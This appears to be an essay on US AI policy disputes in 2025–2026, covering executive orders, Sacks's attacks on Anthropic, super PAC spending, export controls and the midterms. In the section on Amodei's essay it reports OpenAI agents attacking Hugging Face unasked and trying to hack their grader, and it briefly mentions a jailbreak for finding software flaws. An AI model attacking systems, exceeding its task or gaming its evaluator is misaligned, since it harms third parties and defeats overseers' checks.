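The order of 23 July 2025, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers only political bias. Federal agencies may buy only large language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes admitting uncertainty. Ideological neutrality forbids developers to build partisan judgements into a model's answers on purpose unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. If an agency cancels a contract because the company broke these terms, the company pays for removing the model.

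At the signing, Trump said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order itself is fairly mild. In it, Trump concedes that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and he allows exceptions for national security systems. A company that sells the same model to everyone may still find it simplest to meet the government's terms for all its customers.

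In July 2025 the administration was asking for alignment in roughly the sense that Andreessen had overlooked. One of the order's examples is a model that told a user not to "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. An alignment researcher would recognise the problem, because training had given the model a priority that almost nobody wants. Developers also have to train a model to be neutral across thousands of political questions, and then test whether it is.

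In his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump objects that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, "particularly for start-ups", and that states are making companies embed ideological bias in their models. His example of such bias is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he says could force a model to give false results to avoid treating protected groups differently.

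A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so this one uses pressure:

- The attorney general must set up a task force that does nothing but challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and states with such laws lose part of their federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones.
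- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when a state law that requires changes to truthful outputs amounts to a demand for deception.

Commerce's list must include state laws that make models alter truthful answers and laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The disclosure clause is the one relevant to AI safety, because the main state safety laws require developers to publish their plans. Trump's advisers also had to draft a federal law that would override state laws, except those protecting children.

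Congress had already refused to do this itself. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The count exaggerates the agreement, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to drop it once Republican resistance had clearly defeated it. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) records criticism from both parties and objections from some governors. It also notes that the White House seemed to pause the order after a draft leaked in November, while Congress tried and failed again.

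### Sacks against Anthropic

Sacks combined the complaint about safety with the complaint about the left. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a talk in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and asked companies to be open about what they were building. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported Sacks's reply of 14 October, in which he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

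That was still the bootlegger charge. Six days later Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reproduces the exchange, in which Sacks first used Hoffman's praise as evidence against Anthropic and then accused the company of trying to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California.

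The California law is SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and doesn't regulate what a model may say about race, sex or politics. Colorado's law is closer to what Sacks described, but it is about discrimination. Although Sacks was right that Democrats run California, he gave no reason to think that publishing a plan for preventing catastrophes makes a developer's chatbot woke.

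Clark called the attack "perplexing" and told Bloomberg that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) gave a longer answer on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed the company's work for the government, including a $200 million defence agreement, and the former Trump officials on its advisory council. He said that Anthropic preferred one federal standard and had backed SB 53 because Congress was too slow. He also cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most of its rivals.

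On regulatory capture, Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. This refutes the claim that the law was meant to crush startups, but it doesn't fully rule out self-interest. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law burdened it less than a rival of the same size that had published nothing. 404 Media, which is also critical of Clark's "fear-mongering", thought the capture argument would be more compelling from somebody other than Sacks and Musk, who could favour their own companies and investments by working for the president.

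In June 2026 Sacks made the charge more general, saying that narratives of AI catastrophe serve to justify government control. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, replied that concern about AI is bipartisan. They can both be right, because Marcus's reply answers only the suggestion that the fear is confined to one party. People do use frightening predictions to argue for state power, but the predictions are sometimes true, so Sacks's point is a reason to examine a proposed power rather than to disbelieve the danger.

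### What a16z asked for

The firm's policy papers are calmer than Sacks's posts. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (March 2025) asked the White House to "regulate harms, not AI model development". They argue that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law does forbid using one to hurt somebody, and using AI is no defence. They therefore want the government to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights, competition and consumer protection, and to fill any gaps it finds. They say compliance duties on developers would protect consumers only indirectly and would burden startups most, since some have no lawyer on staff.

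They similarly divide the work between governments. Washington should make the rules for AI models because they are sold nationwide and affect defence and foreign relations, while states should police harmful conduct within their borders. The firm also asked for public computing resources for small developers, support for open-source models, and confirmation that copyright law permits training. Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, made the same case on the firm's podcast that September. Neither text treats AI safety as a cult or a project of the left, though the recommendations dismiss some regulation as resting on "speculative fear".

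Regulating use is a reasonable way to treat most technology. A rule about use applies to everybody who does the forbidden thing, with or without AI, and officials don't have to predict which models will be dangerous. But it works only if there is someone to punish and society survives to punish them. For harms that can't be undone, American law often regulates how firms make things. Aircraft manufacturers and drug companies must show regulators that their products are safe before selling them. People who fear a catastrophe from AI think the most powerful models belong with these products, and the comparison with computers doesn't show whether they are right.

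The argument about startups without lawyers is strong against fifty different laws that apply to everyone, but it has little force against SB 53, because a company with $500 million in revenue can afford a lawyer. a16z and Anthropic both prefer one federal rule to fifty state ones, but they disagree about what it should contain and whether the states must wait for it. Amodei objected that the moratorium would have blocked state laws for ten years without replacing them.

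### Leading the Future

When persuasion in Congress failed, Andreessen and Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 as the first large super PAC for the AI industry. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. According to federal records cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the main donors were Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman, who together gave $25 million. The group wants a single national framework that overrides state laws and wants to defeat the lawmakers who push for tougher rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

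Brockman's share is hard to reconcile with the firm's account of the politics. *The Little Tech Agenda* says that large incumbents capture regulators, and OpenAI is one of the largest companies in AI. Yet its president and two champions of startups paid equal amounts to keep the states from regulating. They may all believe that one federal rule would help small firms too, but this is not a case of an incumbent buying safety rules to shut out competitors.

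The group spends through separate arms, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, places it among committees modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024. These committees raise a very large fund, give money to allies or possible allies in both parties, and use the fund to punish a few candidates who favour regulation, which shows other politicians the consequences of opposing them.

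A rival network, Public First, started some months later and supports tighter rules. It too has one arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a connected non-profit, on condition that the money not go to elections, but a gift for policy work can still free other donors' money for campaigns.

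The two networks put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries, by Sledge's count, and $21.3 million of it, or 42%, went into the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One of the candidates, state assembly member Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future targeted him as a warning to other politicians, and the $21.3 million paid for both attacks on him and support for him. The campaign may have been meant to make regulation look politically dangerous, but it also drew attention to AI money when the public was turning against data centres and worrying about jobs. Sledge wrote in October that the primary may have forced the industry to take a less public role.

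Leading the Future looks for Democrats it wants to elect, and it keeps a Republican arm partly because Republicans also disagree with one another about preemption. If AI safety were simply a left-wing cause, a donor who wanted to stop it could give everything to Republicans, as Andreessen largely did in the 2024 presidential race.

The spending on both sides fits Horowitz's 2023 promise to vote on one issue regardless of party, but it is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account of woke regulation arriving through blue states. The Bores race alone could fit the claim that safety is left-wing. Manhattan will elect a Democrat whatever anyone spends, so a donor who believes the claim would still want to choose which Democrat. But that explanation assumes that Democrats differ on safety, and it doesn't explain why supporters of safety rules funded a Republican arm of their own.

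### The restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, signed a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Biden's order had never provided for such a requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to place a licence requirement on one named company instead of writing a general rule. Mayer Brown calls using one against AI models, or against the provision of access to them, unprecedented.

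The letter did not mention American customers, but they lost the models too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying. The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out, so most of what the public knew about the reasons came from the company. Siddiqui (2026), in *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models*, explains that officials were worried about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that let users search software for security flaws. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that competing models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had it too. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the company thought the order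 was disproportionate.

EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic, which Sacks had accused of frightening people into regulation, was asking for a statute, while his own administration had acted by private letter. Lutnick withdrew the requirement after 18 days, on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

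The administration's actions affected other companies besides Anthropic. In his Techdirt post of 29 June, Masnick notes that it also made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, and that officials were reportedly furious with Meta for refusing to let them vet its models in advance. He calls this "a much dumber and much worse version" of what Andreessen and Horowitz had accused Biden of planning. In July 2024 they had warned of a government that would decide which AI the public could have. The candidate they endorsed was now running such a government, and Masnick heard only "crickets" from both men. He takes this as confirmation that they had wanted access and power all along.

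The best defence begins with Horowitz's remark in the 2024 podcast that regulation should wait until something happened that needed it. A model that can find exploitable flaws in other people's software arguably meets that condition. In 2025 the firm recommended that Washington take the lead on models, partly for national security, which is also the purpose of export controls, and Andreessen had accepted controls on chips as early as 2023. The endorsement had also rested on taxes and crypto. A supporter could dislike an 18-day restriction and still think he had chosen the better candidate, particularly after the December order gave a16z much of what it wanted on state laws.

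That is a fair defence of the vote, but it doesn't reconcile the restriction with the principle of regulating use. Regulating use would have meant prosecuting anyone who broke into a computer with Fable 5. The Commerce Department instead stopped a company from supplying the model to people who had done nothing wrong, for reasons it did not disclose. Startups, which Amodei counts among Anthropic's most important customers, lost access along with everyone else. If Biden's Commerce Department had sent the same letter, a16z would have had good reason to cite it as proof of the government control that Andreessen said officials had described to him.

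Masnick's conclusion about motive still goes further than the evidence. The two men's silence towards a friendly president shows that they apply their principle unevenly or prefer to complain in private, but not that they never held it. By then each had put $25 million into a campaign for the AI policy that his firm had set out in writing. Spending that much suggests that the principle wasn't just a pretext, though as investors in AI companies they could also expect to profit if the campaign succeeded.

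## The autumn 2026 dispute and the evidence on whether AI safety is left-wing

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on Twitter. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a large model acquires most of its ability, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

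Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower development for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. Nobody had asked the agents to, and they also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

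He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Now he thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
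2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday.

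### Sacks and Trump respond

Sacks had left his White House post in March and now chaired the president's council of science advisers. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his answer that the companies were free to slow down whenever they liked. He wrote that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they wanted to avoid it. He objected to what they wanted from the government, namely relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process to replace product liability. He also questioned METR's independence.

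*Hey Dario* (2026), a conservative Washington Free Beacon editorial that labels Amodei an effective altruist, quotes more of the post. Sacks argued that a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous claims, and that customers already punish unpredictable models, so trading some power for reliability was good business. "Call it alignment if you want," he added. Sacks used the word much as the researchers do, unlike Andreessen in 2023, and he thought customers wanted more of it.

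This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on any claim about the left. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't, and antitrust law exists to prevent agreements among rivals. Somebody sued within nine days. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a complaint that the four companies' coordination may have harmed their paying subscribers. The suit may fail, but it makes it hard to claim that the companies were only pretending to have a legal problem. Liability is also limited, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and Amodei was worried about damage on that scale.

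Trump responded on Monday 14 September with six posts in which he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the fear that AI would destroy the world was "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or the "Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail anyone needed was a strong and smart president. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, notes that Vance and Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

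Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". That contradicts Sacks, who thought they wanted regulation because it would protect them. Two days later Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. It would be odd for Anthropic to have staged the resignation, since Coxon accused the company of gambling with people's lives and a senior employee agreed.

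### Johnston's count of the backlash

Tyler Johnston studied the online reaction in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", connecting AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All of these had circulated for a long time, and each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

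Johnston concludes that an overlapping network of accounts produced and amplified much of the material. He lists the White House, a16z, the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and three groups that oppose regulation, including Leading the Future. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Johnston counts a16z both as a participant and as a funder of some of the political groups. He also found that people with no known ties to the industry, such as the commentator Brian Roemmele, posted heavily.

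Johnston is a party to the dispute, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter standards at AI companies. He also chose accounts because they were making these attacks, so his data can show who the loudest attackers were but not how much of the wider public's scepticism they caused. The simultaneous spike does not prove coordination, because a thread with 173 million views would have provoked opponents who had never spoken to each other. A fairer test would run the same search on the accounts that promoted Coxon, and Johnston grants that many well-funded groups also work to publicise AI risk. His evidence does show that organisations with money at stake were spreading the "woke" and "cult" labels from the start, so the labels were not simply a popular reaction.

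### Donors and staff

The left-wing label fits the AI safety movement's money and personnel better than it fits anything else about the movement. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune supports Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work. He pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump in 2016 and has since given heavily to Democrats. Bankman-Fried was among the biggest Democratic donors of 2022, although he later said he had secretly given Republicans about as much. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the government's AI Safety Institute under Biden, and Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on Biden's National Security Council, both later joined Anthropic.

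The campaign groups are more politically mixed. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, launched the Public First network. Two newer groups are more plainly partisan. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, helps lead Tomorrow Together, and Guardrails Alliance draws on teachers' unions as well as AI company employees. Gage says both groups aim to make AI industry money toxic and to make Democrats the party that stands up to it.

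Sources disagree on whether those two groups belong to the AI safety movement. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, call them safety PACs. Gage puts them in a separate faction of "AI populists", who think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. By Hashim and Irwin's definition, the movement's election spending leans clearly towards Democrats, while by Gage's, it goes mostly through a network designed to be bipartisan.

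Leading the Future could also be called left-wing if judged by its staff and donors. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who helped found it, worked in Bill Clinton's White House, and Ron Conway, one of its first funders, is a Democratic megadonor. San Francisco's technology companies employ and enrich many Democrats, who are on both sides of this argument. By October, Conway regretted his donation, according to his spokesman, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested. Gage's November count still includes the couple's gift, however.

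### Critics on the left

Some of the harshest critics of the AI safety movement are on the left. Johnston's attackers include a few left-wing commentators, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss the movement's fears as industry hype. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue this more fully in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They treat predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two forms of the same sales pitch, because both make the product seem immensely powerful and distract from the harm companies are doing now.

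Others object to the people and ideas associated with the movement. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, traces the history of the rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky that produced much of the early work on AI risk. He accuses the community of having incubated "race science, and an affection for autocracy", views roughly opposite to woke ones. Andreessen would recognise some other parts of Duncan's account, including the movement's stories of salvation.

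Left-wing critics of monopoly agreed with Sacks on the antitrust question. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, an article in the liberal Washington Monthly. Unlike Sacks, they also propose a way to hold the safety talks. People who distrust Anthropic's motives, whether from the left or the right, can therefore disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

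### What the public thinks

In a poll published by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 8 October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose "too fast". About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which Andreessen had called the reason to hurry.

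Few people thought either party had an advantage on the subject, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. If voters saw AI safety as a Democratic cause, more of them would presumably have said that they trusted the Democrats with it or, if they were Republicans, that they didn't.

Most Americans have reached a conclusion about the speed of AI development similar to the AI safety movement's without reading Yudkowsky or taking money from Moskovitz, but that doesn't make them part of the movement. People in the poll wanted the government to protect workers about as much as they wanted it to keep control of AI, and a Minnesota truck driver told the reporters that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests over hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can attract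 only a limited number of people, while anger at AI billionaires is far more widespread.

Opinion could still divide by party. In experiments published in 2003 by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, students judged a welfare policy mainly by which party he said supported it, and barely by its content. If people judged AI safety the same way, repeating that it is left-wing would eventually turn Republicans against it. The AP-NORC poll dates from September, the month the posts spiked and Trump called the danger a hoax, so it came too early to show whether Republicans were turning against AI safety.

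### Politicians and the federal bills

Elected Democrats have taken up the issue more readily. The day after Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a similar ban and described AI as "the existential crisis of our time". By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models. Two came from Democrats, Representative Lori Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, had one Republican backer.

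The politics of these sponsors, the donors and the former Biden officials are reasonable grounds for calling AI safety left-wing. The people who fund AI safety, work in it and write the bills are mostly Democrats, and a conservative may fairly wonder what else they would do with a new federal regulator. The history of platform moderation gives some support to that worry.

But this case is about the people involved and offers little evidence that the policy itself is left-wing. A requirement to test models or report incidents doesn't favour either party's voters, and Republicans with little sympathy for Democrats have asked for such rules. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill in 2025, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, to make developers submit advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a public call that year to prohibit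 superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin note that Leading the Future still spent $200,000 supporting him in a race he was unlikely to lose.

Trump himself moved within weeks, announcing a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and told Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way to report incidents. The decision to study loss of control suggests that the officials did not think it was a hoax. Reuters quoted Trump in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, though on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust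 regulation". His position by then was close to the one Horowitz had reported in 2024, that AI is scary but America has to win.

### The November results

Reports on the midterms often combined AI money with cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the total at $250 million, of which crypto groups spent $170 million. In the costliest defeat, crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from winning back a Senate seat in Ohio. AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats, according to White's tracker, which Stan (2026) cites in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Gage uses a different tracker and reports $72.3 million. Of that, opponents of regulation, the side a16z funds, spent $27.9 million, less than the $44.4 million spent by safety and populist groups.

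Win rates mean little in this kind of politics because a group can raise its own by giving to candidates who would have won anyway. White found that the crypto network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its roughly $10 million in general election spending into safe seats. The table leaves out safe seats and shows the races that Gage singles out for the two main AI networks.

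| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

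Every Democrat in the table won and all but one of the Republicans lost, whichever network was paying. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so the results are much better evidence about the parties than about AI. The populist groups' record has the same weakness. All 11 of their targets lost, but that counts Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans, and the other was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles.

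The groups' spending is better evidence of whether AI safety is left-wing than the election results are. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported Moskowitz, the Democrat, and the network that Anthropic funds supported Singer, the Republican. Neither choice makes sense if AI safety is a left-wing project and both sides know it. Public First backed at least five Republicans in the races above, and most of that money went to candidates who lost.

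South Carolina was the only contest where AI as an issue may have affected the result. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Graham, but her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a conservative state. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. They were voting about electricity, land and noise as much as about dangerous models, and many of them vote Republican.

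The election losses may make the dispute more partisan. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million and promised to return in 2028. Hashim had predicted before the election that it would come back with a much more partisan plan. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance want AI to be a Democratic issue. Public First, by contrast, needs Republican allies, but most of the Republicans it spent money to support have just lost.
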